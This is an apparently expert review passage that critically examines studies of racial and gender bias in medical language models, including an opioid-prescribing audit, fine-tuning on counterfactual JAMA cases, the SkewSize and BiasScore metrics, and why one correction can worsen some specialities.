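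Their own audit of language models relied mainly on 50 cases that a clinical expert had written for an earlier project. Each case had eight versions, covering four racial groups and both sexes, with the white man as the baseline. Models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and other families rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to offer an opioid, and at what dose. The audit found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests.

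Across 238 comparisons of pain ratings, the largest average difference was 0.17 points, whereas patients with chronic pain generally regard a change of about two points as important. The opioid results were less precise, with differences of up to about ten percentage points. When the researchers corrected for multiple tests within each model separately, six differences remained significant, all favouring Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with its reasoning mode on offered opioids to Black men and women about ten percentage points more often than to white men. Pain ratings did not differ consistently between women and men.

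The choice of model mattered far more. For the white man, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose in 6% of answers and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%. Settings mattered too. With reasoning on, DeepSeek rated pain 0.35 to 0.38 points higher but offered opioids less often, by 9 to 13 percentage points. Gemma recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often when the researchers ran it through an online service instead of on their own computer. The online copy stored its weights more precisely and used different software, so the cause is unclear.

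A model can treat patients equally and still treat them poorly. The expert's preferred answer in all 50 cases was a low-dose opioid, but Llama 3.2 gave that answer only 5% of the time because it recommended the high dose for almost everyone. A correction aimed at equality would have almost nothing to fix in this model. Because withholding an opioid was never the right choice, the cases also can't show whether a model is biased when withholding one is correct. In nine of the 17 model set-ups tested on these cases, the white man was offered an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room for anyone else to be offered one more often.

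The researchers also found a possible safeguard by accident. When they included the patient's own pain score in a pilot test, the four models repeated it in 61% to 100% of answers. The researchers removed the score because it hid the models' own judgement, but including it might be useful in practice. A model that copies the patient's rating can't lower it because of race or sex, though either could still affect the treatment it recommends.

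### When medicine is wrong about biology

Allowing exceptions to equal treatment is risky because medicine has often been wrong about biological differences, especially between races. Young and Matthews describe a study in which half of the white medical students and trainee doctors sampled believed false claims about differences between Black and white people. Those who believed them rated a Black patient's pain lower.

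Language models have learned similar claims. *Same child, different risk* cites an earlier finding that four major commercial models repeated debunked ideas about race and medicine. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, reviewers found racial bias in an answer about estimating kidney function and gender bias in one about heart attacks. Another answer suggested that people of African descent may respond differently to opioids for genetic reasons. If developers accepted such a broad claim as a reason to treat racial groups differently, a model could recommend less pain relief for Black patients and still pass a fairness test.

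This risk is a good reason to make identical answers the default and to require field-specific evidence for every exception. Banning exceptions completely would also be harmful, because the women in the 3-to-1 example would go untested. The standard of evidence should probably be higher for race than for sex. Van Aken and colleagues cite earlier research showing that clinical notes often record ethnicity incorrectly, so even a large data set may be misleading about ethnic differences.

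Bellibatlu and colleagues included a list of possible exceptions in FairMedAgent, their software for testing clinical models. For certain combinations of a patient characteristic and a clinical decision, the list specifies in advance which direction of difference is medically defensible, and only differences in that direction can be exempt. For example, an entry for anorexia might allow a higher estimate for women with vague symptoms, but not the higher rate of diagnosis in men that McCalla and colleagues found. Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote the entries themselves, and clinicians have not formally approved them. A list meant for hospitals would also need to limit the size of each difference, since a 3-to-1 ratio can't justify a model that diagnoses women ten times as often.

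Exceptions like these apply to particular conditions and decisions, so a speciality may be too broad for them. Cardiology, for example, covers both heart failure, which is about equally common in men and women, and aortic aneurysms, which are not. Even when the right answers differ, they don't necessarily require separate corrections. One pooled training set could teach a model to recommend equal pain relief and to estimate different risks of anorexia, as long as clinicians had checked the answers.

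## Fine-tuning on counterfactual patients: the overall result

Benkirane and colleagues, at University College London, tried pooled training of this kind without clinicians to check their cases. Their suggestion that debiasing may need to differ by speciality comes from this experiment, so it matters how well the pooled correction worked overall. Their October 2024 preprint has not been revised, and the conference version, published in April 2025, has the same abstract.

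### Fifteen versions of each patient

The cases come from the Clinical Challenge series in the *JAMA* family of medical journals. Each describes a patient in about 250 words, asks a question such as what to do next, and offers four answers. A discussion of 500 to 600 words then explains the best answer. The cases are deliberately difficult, so a model may behave differently on routine ones.

Benkirane and colleagues collected 1,734 cases published between July 2013 and August 2024 and wrote text-matching rules to find each patient's age, gender and ethnicity. They dropped cases about pregnancy or women's health, and cases that already mentioned ethnicity. They then rewrote each remaining case with male, female and gender-neutral patients described as Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic or white, producing up to 15 new versions per case. They also shuffled the four answers, because models sometimes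 favour a particular position in a list.

The exclusions remove the most obvious warranted differences, but probably not all of them. For example, cases of abdominal aortic aneurysm, which is more common in men, could have stayed in. A clinician could have looked for such cases, and the researchers list the lack of clinical input among their limitations.

The researchers divided the cases by date. The training set had 858 original cases from 2020 or earlier, the validation set (used to choose the training settings) had 162 from 2021 and 2022, and the test set had 96 from 2023 onwards. This kept every version of a patient in the same set, so they never tested a model on a patient from its training data.

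It is less clear which specialities each set contained. An appendix lists dermatology, general medicine, diagnostic tests and oncology for training, and only cardiology and neurology for validation and testing. If the appendix is right, the test measured how well the correction carried over to fields the model hadn't been fine-tuned on. But the researchers report results for seven fields, including ophthalmology and psychiatry, which are in neither list, so the appendix must be incomplete or wrong.

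### One model to answer, another to explain

The researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o mini, the same 2024 model that Tsintsiper and colleagues tested on their 50 cases. One copy received a case and its four options and learned to reply with only the letter of the right answer. The other also received the right answer and learned to write the explanation.

| | Answer model | Explanation model |
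|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,409 | 4,044 |
| Passes through the examples | 2 | 3 |
| Examples per update of the weights | 32 | 2 |
| Updates in total (calculated) | about 88 | about 6,066 |
| Step size, relative to the default | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The explanation model therefore had nearly 70 times as many updates as the answer model, with a larger step size, so its behaviour very likely changed more.

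The answer model was also trained on only about a tenth of the 13,608 versions in the training set. If the researchers spread its 1,409 examples evenly over the 858 cases, most patients appeared in only one or two versions. The groups could still be balanced overall, but the model would rarely have been trained on both versions in a counterfactual pair.

The researchers did not train a comparison model on the same journal cases without the added identities, so they can't separate the effect of the balanced groups from the effect of practice on the cases.

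### Did the gender gap shrink?

The preprint's main results table shows how accuracy on the test cases differed between versions:

| Difference in accuracy, in percentage points | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Female compared with neutral | +2.49 | −2.49 |
| Male compared with neutral | +0.93 | −3.49 |
| Arab compared with no stated ethnicity | −0.98 | +5.48 |
| Asian compared with no stated ethnicity | −3.47 | +2.51 |
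| Black compared with no stated ethnicity | +2.48 | −2.44 |
| Hispanic compared with no stated ethnicity | −1.49 | +2.51 |
| White compared with no stated ethnicity | −3.47 | +1.52 |

Benkirane and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning successfully reduced gender bias in the answers, which is true only if we compare men with women. The original model was 1.56 points more accurate for women than for men, and fine-tuning reduced this gap to 1.00 point. But the neutral version went from the lowest accuracy to the highest, and the largest gap between any two of the three versions grew from 2.49 to 3.49 points.

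The comparison between men and women is probably more important for a hospital, since medical records nearly always state the patient's sex. The neutral version tests whether mentioning sex at all affects the model's accuracy, and the fine-tuned model did worse on this test than the original.

We also can't tell from these figures whether anyone received worse answers. If accuracy on the neutral version had risen from 50% to 56%, for example, accuracy for men would have risen from 50.9% to 52.5%, even though men went from 0.9 points ahead of the neutral version to 3.5 points behind it. The table lists only differences, so we would need the accuracies themselves to check.

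The researchers support their conclusion with a measure called equality of odds. Strictly defined, it requires a model to be equally likely to give each answer to patients from different groups when the correct answer is the same. A model that tests for a disease, for example, must detect the same share of sick men as of sick women, and wrongly diagnose the same share of healthy men as of healthy women.

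The figures that Benkirane and colleagues report under this name are much simpler. In their tests of different prompts, each figure is the highest group accuracy minus the lowest. GPT-3.5 scored 39.92% for men, 40.49% for women and 40.57% for the neutral version, which gives an "equality of odds" of 0.65. By this calculation, the gender figure for the fine-tuned model should have risen from 0.02 to 0.03, but the preprint reports a fall from 0.02 to 0.01. That fits only if the researchers left out the neutral version, although they describe the result as more balanced performance "relative to the neutral case".

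Whichever gap we choose, the change is tiny for a test with 96 original cases. The gap between men and women improved by 0.56 points, which is equivalent to about half a case. The researchers tested several versions of each case, but this does not add new patients, just as Tsintsiper and colleagues' repeated runs did not.

### The change in ethnic gaps

Fine-tuning reversed every ethnic difference in the table. Accuracy fell for Black patients and rose for the other four groups, relative to cases with no stated ethnicity. The gap between the highest and lowest groups grew from 5.95 to 7.92 points, which matches the reported rise in equality of odds from 0.06 to 0.08.

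The original model was 5.95 points more accurate for Black patients than for white patients, whereas the fine-tuned model was 3.96 points less accurate for them. Fine-tuning made the gap smaller but reversed it. This is progress if only the size of the gap matters, but the reversal could add to the disadvantages that Black patients already face.

As a rough calculation, suppose the model gets exactly one of two versions right in 10% of the 96 cases. The standard error of the accuracy gap, which is its typical chance variation, would be √(0.10 ÷ 96), or about 3.2 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 2.5 points in either direction. Each ethnicity had up to three gender versions per case, which would reduce the error somewhat. The results table gives no confidence intervals, so it is hard to say more than that the ethnic gaps may have grown.

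In an earlier experiment in the same study, Benkirane and colleagues first varied only gender and then varied gender and ethnicity together. In GPT-3.5, men's accuracy advantage over the neutral version rose from zero to 3.77 points, and the researchers attributed such changes to the introduction of ethnicity. But the two tests used different cases, which could also explain the different gender gaps. The first used 200 cases from oncology, psychiatry and surgery, while the second used 72 from oncology and paediatrics. The second set was evidently easier, since all three models' overall accuracy was 8 to 13 points higher on it.

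### How to read SkewSize

Benkirane and colleagues' other main measure is SkewSize. After fine-tuning, it moved from −0.25 to −0.02 on gender and from −0.49 to 0.60 on ethnicity. They regard zero as the best value, so they read the gender result as an improvement and the ethnicity result as a sign that ethnic differences had grown.

Albuquerque, Schrouff and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Model Bias Requires Characterizing its Mistakes*, designed SkewSize to find patterns in a model's errors that accuracy can miss. In their example, a model that guesses people's occupations from photographs may recognise male and female doctors equally often but, when it errs, mistake the women for nurses and the men for surgeons.

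The calculation has two steps. The first takes all the examples with the same right answer and measures how strongly the model's answers depend on the person's group. This measure, called Cramér's V, runs from 0 (no connection) to 1 (a perfect connection). The second step takes the values of V for all the right answers and calculates their skewness, which describes how lopsided they are:

SkewSize = average of (V − mean)³ ÷ [average of (V − mean)²]^(3/2)

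The result is positive when most of the values are low and a few are much higher, and negative when most are high and a few are much lower. These invented examples have four possible right answers:

| Values of V | Average V | SkewSize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| 0.05, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.20 | −1.15 |
| 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 |

A SkewSize of zero is a poor target. The third model has a SkewSize of zero even though it is by far the most biased. If a model had no bias, every V would be zero and the formula would divide zero by zero.

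Albuquerque and colleagues treat higher values as better, since they prefer a model with few strongly biased classes to one with many. By that standard, the change on ethnicity from −0.49 to 0.60 was an improvement, the opposite of what Benkirane and colleagues concluded. Skewness does not measure how strong the bias was, because it stays the same if every V rises by the same amount. Albuquerque and colleagues recommend using SkewSize alongside accuracy-based measures, and checking the individual values of V when the details matter.

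The measure also works better for classifying occupations than for multiple-choice questions, because mistaking a female doctor for a nurse follows a recognisable stereotype. The classes in the medical test were probably the letters A to D. If so, answering B instead of C meant something different in every case, and the skewness of only four values would be very sensitive to chance.

### Right answers with biased explanations

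The explanation model changed much more, and its wording for women and men became much more alike. Benkirane and colleagues used BiasScore, which measures how far the words of a text lean feminine (positive) or masculine (negative). The median score of explanations about women fell from 3.02 to 0.13. For men, averaging the published scores across the ethnic categories gives a change from about −1.6 to −0.4.

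This doesn't necessarily mean the medical reasoning had become fairer. In the researchers' examples, "she is sick" scores 0.22 and "he is sick" scores −0.14, so the pronoun alone can change the result. The journal's discussions are often more about the disease than the patient. The sample in the appendix, for instance, opens by describing syphilis tests. A model that learned to write in this style might use "she" and "he" less often.

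A model's explanations are still worth testing separately, because a multiple-choice score measures only whether it picked the right answer. For example, a model might correctly choose an urgent scan for a man and a woman with the same chest pain. It might say the man needs the scan because he could have a torn artery, and the woman needs it because she is anxious and wants reassurance. Both answers are correct, but a doctor who reads the second explanation may treat the woman's scan as less urgent.

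Benkirane and colleagues found a milder version of this mismatch in GPT-3.5. When they added an instruction to avoid bias, its accuracy for Arab patients did not change, but the BiasScore of its explanations moved by 0.51 in the feminine direction. For patients with no stated ethnicity, the score barely changed (−0.01).

They conclude that correct answers "can be based on biased reasoning". Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that the wording of an explanation can change while accuracy does not. They prompted the models to give the answer letter before the explanation. Language models write from left to right, so the explanation cannot have influenced the letter. The fine-tuned explanation model received the correct answer, so it didn't choose one. Biased explanations could mislead a doctor, but they are weak evidence about how a model reached its answer.

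The researchers also used a technique called SHAP to estimate which words in a case predicted a right or wrong answer. They report that with one Claude model, the value for "black" went from −0.71 under the short debiasing instruction to −0.36 under a longer one, which would mean a weaker association with wrong answers. But their table lists −0.36 for "demonstrate" and doesn't include "black" among the top five words for the longer instruction. The reported improvement may be a misreading of the table.

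### Asking the model to avoid bias

Prompting takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning, so the researchers also tested three prompts on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They used 140 original cases from surgery, paediatrics, neurology, psychiatry and ophthalmology. The first prompt asked for an answer and an explanation. The second added a request to avoid bias and gender stereotyping. The third asked the model to consider the patient's background and its own possible biases before answering.

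No prompt was best for every model. Judged by the largest accuracy gap between the male, female and neutral versions, the plain prompt did best in three models, the short instruction in three others and the longer instruction in the remaining two. With 140 cases and no gap larger than about three points, much of this pattern could be chance.

A smaller gap could also come with lower accuracy. In GPT-4 Turbo, the short instruction reduced the gap from 1.40 to 1.33 points but lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 3.9 points in all three versions. In GPT-4o, the longer prompt raised accuracy by two to three points and left the gap almost unchanged, at about two points. Most hospitals would surely prefer the second outcome, although the first would rank higher if only the gaps were compared.

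The longer prompt may not have had a fair test. It told the model to think about bias before giving its final answer, but the required format put the answer letter first. A model that followed the format would have written its reasoning about bias after the answer, too late to affect it.

The study does not show whether fine-tuning works better than prompting, because the two experiments used different cases and GPT-4o mini took part only in the fine-tuning. To compare the two methods, the researchers would have had to give the debiasing prompts to the original GPT-4o mini and test it on the same 96 cases as the fine-tuned model.

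### Follow-up work

All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them. No one appears to have published a replication of the fine-tuning experiment on a newer model. Access to the data may be one obstacle. The preprint links to an online repository for its code and cases, but *AMQA* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the data set is not publicly available.

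Xiao and colleagues built a larger test from 801 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They argue that changing one word, such as "male" to "female", is too weak to expose much bias. Their versions add a description of the patient's background, which language models wrote with the aim of provoking biased answers. The researchers then compared their results with those that Benkirane and colleagues had published for the same two models:

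| Accuracy gap | Model | One-word changes | Added descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.50% | 16.85% |
| Male and female | GPT-4o | 1.50% | 14.11% |
| White and Black | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.07% | 20.10% |
| White and Black | GPT-4o | 4.23% | 18.73% |

These larger gaps don't estimate how often ordinary patients would receive different answers, because the software could rewrite a description up to twice if it failed to change a test model's answer. The two studies also used different medical questions, and a longer description can affect a model's answer for reasons unrelated to race or sex, as Yang and colleagues' paraphrases showed.

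Even so, the comparison is a reason to be careful with the fine-tuning result. The original GPT-4o mini had a gap of only 1.56 points between men and women, so the test left little room for improvement. A model could also pass a test of one-word changes and still respond badly to a fuller description of a patient's life. Later audits have begun to vary such details separately. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), for example, adds a single phrase to each emergency case, such as a note that the patient is uninsured or needs an interpreter.

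## The same fine-tuned model in seven specialities

Across all the test cases, fine-tuning made explanations about women and men much more alike, as measured by BiasScore. Benkirane and colleagues also scored the explanations in each medical field before and after fine-tuning. Some fields' scores moved closer to neutral and others moved further away, so the researchers suggested that debiasing may need to differ by speciality.

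### How BiasScore works

A text encoder is a model that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. We can picture each embedding as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and one direction in that space may correspond to gender.

To find it, the researchers took 100 sentences from film reviews and television dialogue, swapped the gendered words in each, such as "she" for "he", and subtracted one embedding from the other in every pair. Suppose an encoder gave each sentence only two numbers, with "He is late" at (1, 4) and "She is late" at (3, 4.2). The difference is (2, 0.2), so gender lies almost entirely in the first number. The differences between real pairs vary slightly, so the researchers used principal component analysis to find the single direction that accounts for the most variation. That direction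 explained 73% of the variation, and they used it as the gender direction.

The score itself comes from Dolci, Azzalini and Tanelli (2023), in *Improving Gender-Related Fairness in Sentence Encoders*:

BiasScore = sum over all words of (cosine similarity to the gender direction × importance of the word)

Cosine similarity measures how closely a word's vector aligns with the gender direction, from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). For each position in a sentence's embedding, the encoder keeps the highest value that any word supplies, and a word's importance is the share of positions it supplies. In "A man is playing the saxophone", the word "saxophone" supplied 1,106 of the 4,096 positions, so its importance was 27%. Openly gendered words such as "she" and "father" count as zero because they state a person's sex rather than a stereotype.

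Dolci and colleagues give the example "She likes the new pink dress":

| Word | Importance | Cosine similarity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 12.1% | not counted | 0 |
| likes | 17.5% | −0.057 | −0.010 |
| the | 8.4% | −0.102 | −0.009 |
| new | 14.7% | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| pink | 12.8% | 0.257 | 0.033 |
| dress | 14.9% | 0.286 | 0.042 |

In this sentence, the feminine contributions add up to 0.076 and the masculine ones to −0.019, which gives a midpoint of 0.028. Benkirane and colleagues average this midpoint over many explanations and call the result the "Median BiasScore", although their formula contains no median.

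A text can score zero and still contain gendered associations, because the feminine and masculine totals can cancel out. In the researchers' prompting experiment, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations about patients of unstated gender averaged a feminine total of 1.00 and a masculine total of −1.00, for a score of 0.00. Dolci and colleagues also defined a version of the score that adds up the sizes of all the contributions regardless of direction, and these explanations would have scored high on it.

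### The encoder's own associations

The embeddings of GPT-4o mini's explanations came from a separate encoder, all-distilroberta-v1. GPT-4o mini is a closed model, so the researchers couldn't examine its internal representations. They write in their abstract that "gender bias in LLM embeddings varies significantly across medical specialities", but they did not measure the fine-tuned model's embeddings.

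This matters because encoders have stereotypes of their own. Dolci and colleagues designed BiasScore to find them, and it worked reasonably well on everyday sentences. Of more than 600,000 sentences, descriptions of beauty pageants, make-up and pink bikinis scored highest, and descriptions of football and baseball scored lowest. When the team retrained an encoder without the 5% of training examples that had the strongest scores, its average result on six tests of gender stereotypes fell from 1.25 to 1.01, and its accuracy on other language tasks did not drop.

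Benkirane and colleagues instead used the score to judge text that another model had written. If their encoder associates the vocabulary of cardiology with men, even a fair explanation of a heart attack will get a masculine score. Their calibration examples include odd results of this kind. Describing "they" as a nurse scores 0.73, more feminine than describing "she" as a nurse (0.42). A woman described as a CEO scores 0.44, slightly more feminine than the woman described as a nurse.

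Modern encoders also adjust each word's embedding to the rest of the sentence. When Dolci and colleagues repeated the pink dress example with a newer encoder, every word took on the gender of "she". Even "the" had a cosine similarity of 0.40, higher than "pink" (0.35) or "dress" (0.37). Benkirane and colleagues used the same general type of encoder, so their scores probably depend partly on how often an explanation mentions the patient's sex, even though the gendered words count as zero.

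Comparing scores before and after training can still be informative, because the encoder scores text the same way both times. But a score of zero doesn't reliably indicate neutrality. The physicians' published discussions, which supplied the explanations for training, would have been a better reference point. If the journal's cardiology discussions average about −1.9, a model that scores −1.9 has just learned to write like them.

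### The scores before and after training

Benkirane and colleagues report these scores by field. The last column is calculated from the other two:

| Field | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | 0.88 | −1.83 | −2.71 |
| Ophthalmology | 1.38 | 0.33 | −1.05 |
| Cardiology | −1.24 | −1.94 | −0.70 |
| Neurosurgery | −0.76 | −0.87 | −0.11 |
| General medicine | 0.49 | −0.28 | −0.77 |
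| Dermatology | 0.50 | 0.01 | −0.49 |
| Psychiatry | 0.97 | −0.56 | −1.53 |

All seven fields moved in the masculine direction. Ophthalmology, general medicine, dermatology and psychiatry ended closer to zero, while diagnostic cases, cardiology and neurosurgery ended further away.

The researchers do not summarise the table as a whole. A recalculation from their figures, counting every field equally, gives:

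| | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.32 | −0.73 |
| Average distance from zero | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Standard deviation between fields | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The pooled correction moved the average score from slightly feminine to more strongly masculine. The specialities ended almost as far from zero as they had started, and almost as far apart from each other.

The diagnostic cases have a large influence on these averages. Without them, the average distance from zero falls from 0.89 to 0.67, a moderate improvement. The change in neurosurgery is so small that it would be fairer to call that field unchanged. The evidence that fine-tuning made some fields worse therefore comes mainly from diagnostic cases and cardiology.

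Further training has shifted a medical model toward male pronouns before. *Hurtful Words* (2020) compared a model trained on scientific text with a version further trained on clinical notes. The original model was slightly more likely to predict female pronouns in sample notes, but the retrained one predicted male pronouns almost exclusively. Gender differences were significant in two of eight note categories for the original model and in seven for the retrained one. The researchers attributed the shift to the training notes, in which nearly all of the conditions they tested were more common among men.

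That explanation fits the newer experiment less well, because Benkirane and colleagues had balanced their training cases by gender. The 2020 study also used a more direct measure, the probabilities the model assigned to male and female pronouns. These are much harder to get from a closed model like GPT-4o mini than from an open one.

Five of the seven fields kept the same order after training. From most to least feminine score, they were ophthalmology, dermatology, general medicine, neurosurgery and cardiology. Lasting differences in bias could produce this pattern, but so could the subject matter. Explanations of eye disease and heart disease use different words whichever model writes them, and the encoder may place those words at different points along the gender direction.

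### A disputed minus sign

The largest change in the table may be partly a misprint. Benkirane and colleagues write in their text that the fine-tuned model had an "extreme masculine bias" in diagnostic cases, but they give the score as 1.83 without a minus sign, which would mean a feminine bias. They also write that diagnostic cases and ophthalmology had the most feminine scores in both models, which can't be true if the fine-tuned model's diagnostic score was −1.83.

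If the correct score for diagnostic cases is positive, they moved in the feminine direction and only the other six fields moved in the masculine direction. The average score after training would be −0.21 instead of −0.73. The standard deviation between fields would rise from 0.89 to 1.07 instead of falling to 0.81, so training would have made the fields less alike. The sign doesn't affect the distance from zero, so diagnostic cases would still have moved further from it than any other field.

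The researchers' scores by patient group suggest that the diagnostic score is positive, though this is only a rough check. Averaged over the 15 combinations of gender and stated ethnicity, the score fell by 0.58, from 0.52 to −0.06. The average across fields falls by a similar amount, 0.53, if the diagnostic score is positive, but by 1.05 if it is negative.

This check is inconclusive because some fields had more cases than others. With a negative score, the two sets of results could still agree if diagnostic cases and cardiology together accounted for less than a fifth of the explanations. But then the two fields that got clearly worse would represent at most about 17 of the 96 original patients.

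### Few patients and unclear categories

If the 96 original cases were divided evenly among the seven specialities, each would have fewer than 14, no matter how many versions of each case the researchers wrote. Their table doesn't include the number of cases in each speciality or any confidence intervals, and they acknowledge that a larger set of original cases could have given a better picture of bias across specialities.

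The scores by ethnicity show roughly how much the averages can vary. After fine-tuning, explanations about women averaged −0.34 when the patient was Arab and 1.00 when she was white. The test cases were roughly the same, with only the stated ethnicity changed. Either the ethnic label strongly affects the wording, or averages over nearly 100 cases are quite noisy. The average scores in five of the seven fields changed by less than this difference of 1.34, and they come from far fewer cases.

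Two of the seven categories are not really specialities. "Diagnostic" is the journals' series on interpreting test results, which includes tests from cardiology and oncology. The syphilis case in the appendix belongs to this series, although the patient's main complaint is a skin condition. "General" covers cases from the main *JAMA* journal, which could come from many fields. The appendix lists a neurology series but none for neurosurgery, so the neurosurgery row may be mislabelled.

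The most dramatic result in the table therefore comes from a type of article that doesn't correspond to any hospital department. If we leave out that category and general medicine, the average distance from zero falls from 0.97 to 0.74, and cardiology is the only one of the remaining five specialities that clearly got worse.

### Did unfamiliar fields do worse?

A correction might fail in fields that were missing from its training data. Checking this requires knowing which fields the training set contained, but the appendix's list is incomplete and ambiguous. The training row ends with a comma, so the six listed fields probably form one list that applies to all three sets, which would then differ only in the years when their cases were published. If each row is instead read separately, the list leaves cardiology and neurology out of training.

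Cardiology was missing from training and got worse, but diagnostic cases got worse by more even though they were in the training set. The average distance from zero rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.71, in the three scored fields with training cases (diagnostic cases, general medicine and dermatology) and fell from 1.09 to 0.93 in the other four.

If there was a single list, the model trained on cardiology cases and still moved further from zero in that field. Assuming that "neurosurgery" means neurology, the only unfamiliar fields were ophthalmology and psychiatry, and both moved closer to zero. So unfamiliar fields did not do worse overall on either reading, but there are too few fields to conclude that they did better.

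### Longer texts may get larger scores

Dolci and colleagues measure each word's importance as a percentage of the whole sentence. The percentages can't add up to more than 100%, so neither the feminine nor the masculine total can exceed 1 in size, and their midpoint can't exceed 0.5. The most extreme of their 600,000 sentences scored only about −0.15.

Benkirane and colleagues report much larger midpoints, up to 3.70 for the original model's explanations about Black women. They must have scaled the score differently. They had to process long explanations in overlapping chunks, and if they added up the results, longer explanations would tend to get larger scores. For example, 15 sentences scoring 0.2 each would total 3.0, even though none was strongly gendered.

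The prompting experiment is consistent with this. GPT-4 Turbo's explanations about women scored an average of 0.71 with the plain prompt and 2.60 with the prompt that asked it to discuss possible biases and the patient's background. The extra discussion would have made the explanations longer and mentioned the patient more often, and either could have raised the score.

Longer explanations could account for some of the deterioration after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning made the cardiology explanations 56% longer without changing how gendered their wording was, their score would go from −1.24 to −1.94. A 14% increase in length would be enough to explain the change in neurosurgery. Longer explanations are plausible because the published discussions used for training were long. Length can't explain why the scores for psychiatry and general medicine changed from feminine to masculine, or why the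 score for ophthalmology fell.

The researchers also used a second measure, GenderBias, which compares the embedding of the whole explanation with the gender direction. It doesn't add up words, so it should depend less on length. They quote it before and after training for two of the fields:

| Field | Measure | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Distance from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | BiasScore | −1.24 | −1.94 | Larger |
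| Cardiology | GenderBias | −0.27 | −0.20 | Smaller |
| General medicine | BiasScore | 0.49 | −0.28 | Smaller |
| General medicine | GenderBias | −0.01 | −0.12 | Larger |

The two measures give conflicting results for both fields. Cardiology, which most clearly got worse on the other measure, improved slightly on GenderBias. For diagnostic cases, GenderBias after fine-tuning was 0.02, which is close to neutral and hard to reconcile with an extreme bias in either direction. A hospital deciding which departments need a separate correction would get different answers from the two measures.

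### The missing comparison between women and men

A field's score combines explanations about women, men and patients of unstated gender. It measures whether the wording leans feminine or masculine on average, but not whether the model writes differently about women and men. The score can therefore move away from zero while the model writes about the two sexes more equally.

Suppose a model's explanations in one field score 3.1 on average for women and −1.3 for men. The field's score, ignoring the neutral versions, is 0.9. After training, the averages are −1.7 for women and −1.9 for men, so the field's score is −1.8. That is twice as far from zero, but the gap between women and men has shrunk from 4.4 to 0.2. If bias means an unwarranted difference between patient groups, the training has removed nearly all of it.

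These figures are invented, but they resemble the actual scores for diagnostic cases. Across the whole test set, the gap between explanations about women and men fell from about 4.6 to 0.5. The gap must have shrunk substantially in at least some fields, and it may have shrunk substantially even in fields whose scores moved away from zero.

The researchers could have calculated this gap for each field from the explanations they already had. Using the gap would also have reduced the problem with the encoder's own associations. If cardiology vocabulary lowers the score of every cardiology explanation by a similar amount, subtracting the men's score from the women's removes most of that effect.

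Even a gap of this kind would be only a difference in wording, because the explanation model did not choose the answers. The researchers compared accuracy between patient groups only for all specialities combined. Their results by speciality are therefore not evidence that fine-tuning led to worse diagnoses or treatment choices in any of them.

### From the scores to the recommendation

Benkirane and colleagues trained no speciality-specific model, so their recommendation is a reasonable hypothesis inferred from one fine-tuned model's scores in seven categories. The changes range from −0.11 in neurosurgery to −2.71 in diagnostic cases, and even if the diagnostic score were positive, they would range from −1.53 to 0.95. If differences of this size recurred with more patients and repeated training runs, they would show that one correction can affect the wording in some fields much more than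 in others. In this experiment, small samples or changes in length could have produced much of the variation.

These results alone do not show that separate corrections would work better. A model fine-tuned only on cardiology cases would have had fewer examples, and its training answers would have come from the same journals in the same style. If that style causes cardiology's masculine score, a separate correction could have produced the same score or a more extreme one.

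The researchers suggest that a mixture of experts could handle differences in gender representation between specialities, but they did not build or test one. In this design, different parts of a system specialise in different kinds of input.

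## Why one correction can reduce one bias and increase another

A correction can increase bias in some specialities even if it works as its developers intended. This happens most simply when specialities start with biases on opposite sides of neutral and the correction shifts them all in the same direction by the same amount.

### One shift for every field

Suppose that *n* fields have biases b₁ to bₙ, where zero means no unwarranted lean, and that a correction adds the same number, *s*, to each of them. To keep the remaining biases small overall, developers could choose the *s* that gives the lowest sum of squares (the method of least squares):

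(b₁ + s)² + (b₂ + s)² + … + (bₙ + s)²

The slope of this sum is 2 × (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ + ns), which is zero when *s* is minus the average bias. The best shared shift therefore brings the average bias to zero.

In the fine-tuning experiment by Benkirane and colleagues, the original model's BiasScores averaged 0.32 over the seven fields. The best shared shift would therefore have been −0.32:

| Field | Original score | After a shift of −0.32 | Distance from zero |
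|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmology | 1.38 | 1.06 | Smaller |
| Psychiatry | 0.97 | 0.65 | Smaller |
| Diagnostic | 0.88 | 0.56 | Smaller |
| Dermatology | 0.50 | 0.18 | Smaller |
| General medicine | 0.49 | 0.17 | Smaller |
| Neurosurgery | −0.76 | −1.08 | Larger |
| Cardiology | −1.24 | −1.56 | Larger |

Five fields improve and two get worse. The average squared score falls only from 0.89 to 0.79 because the remaining 0.79 is the variance between the fields, which no shared shift can reduce.

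When the average is positive, the correction makes a field more biased if its original score is less than half the average. This includes every field with a negative score and fields that were already nearly neutral. For example, a field with a score of 0.10 would end at −0.22.

Large fields have more influence on the shift, because training usually counts every case equally. The average then becomes a weighted one:

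s = −(n₁b₁ + n₂b₂ + …) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Here n₁ is the number of cases in the first field, and so on. If a training set has 40 cardiology cases and ten from each of the other six fields, the weighted average is −0.15, so the best shift is now +0.15. Cardiology's bias shrinks to −1.09 and neurosurgery's to −0.61, while the other five fields get worse. This differs from the first result only because the mix of cases has changed. If developers gave every field equal weight, they would get the first result again, in which cardiology gets worse.

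### Why fine-tuning need not act like a constant shift

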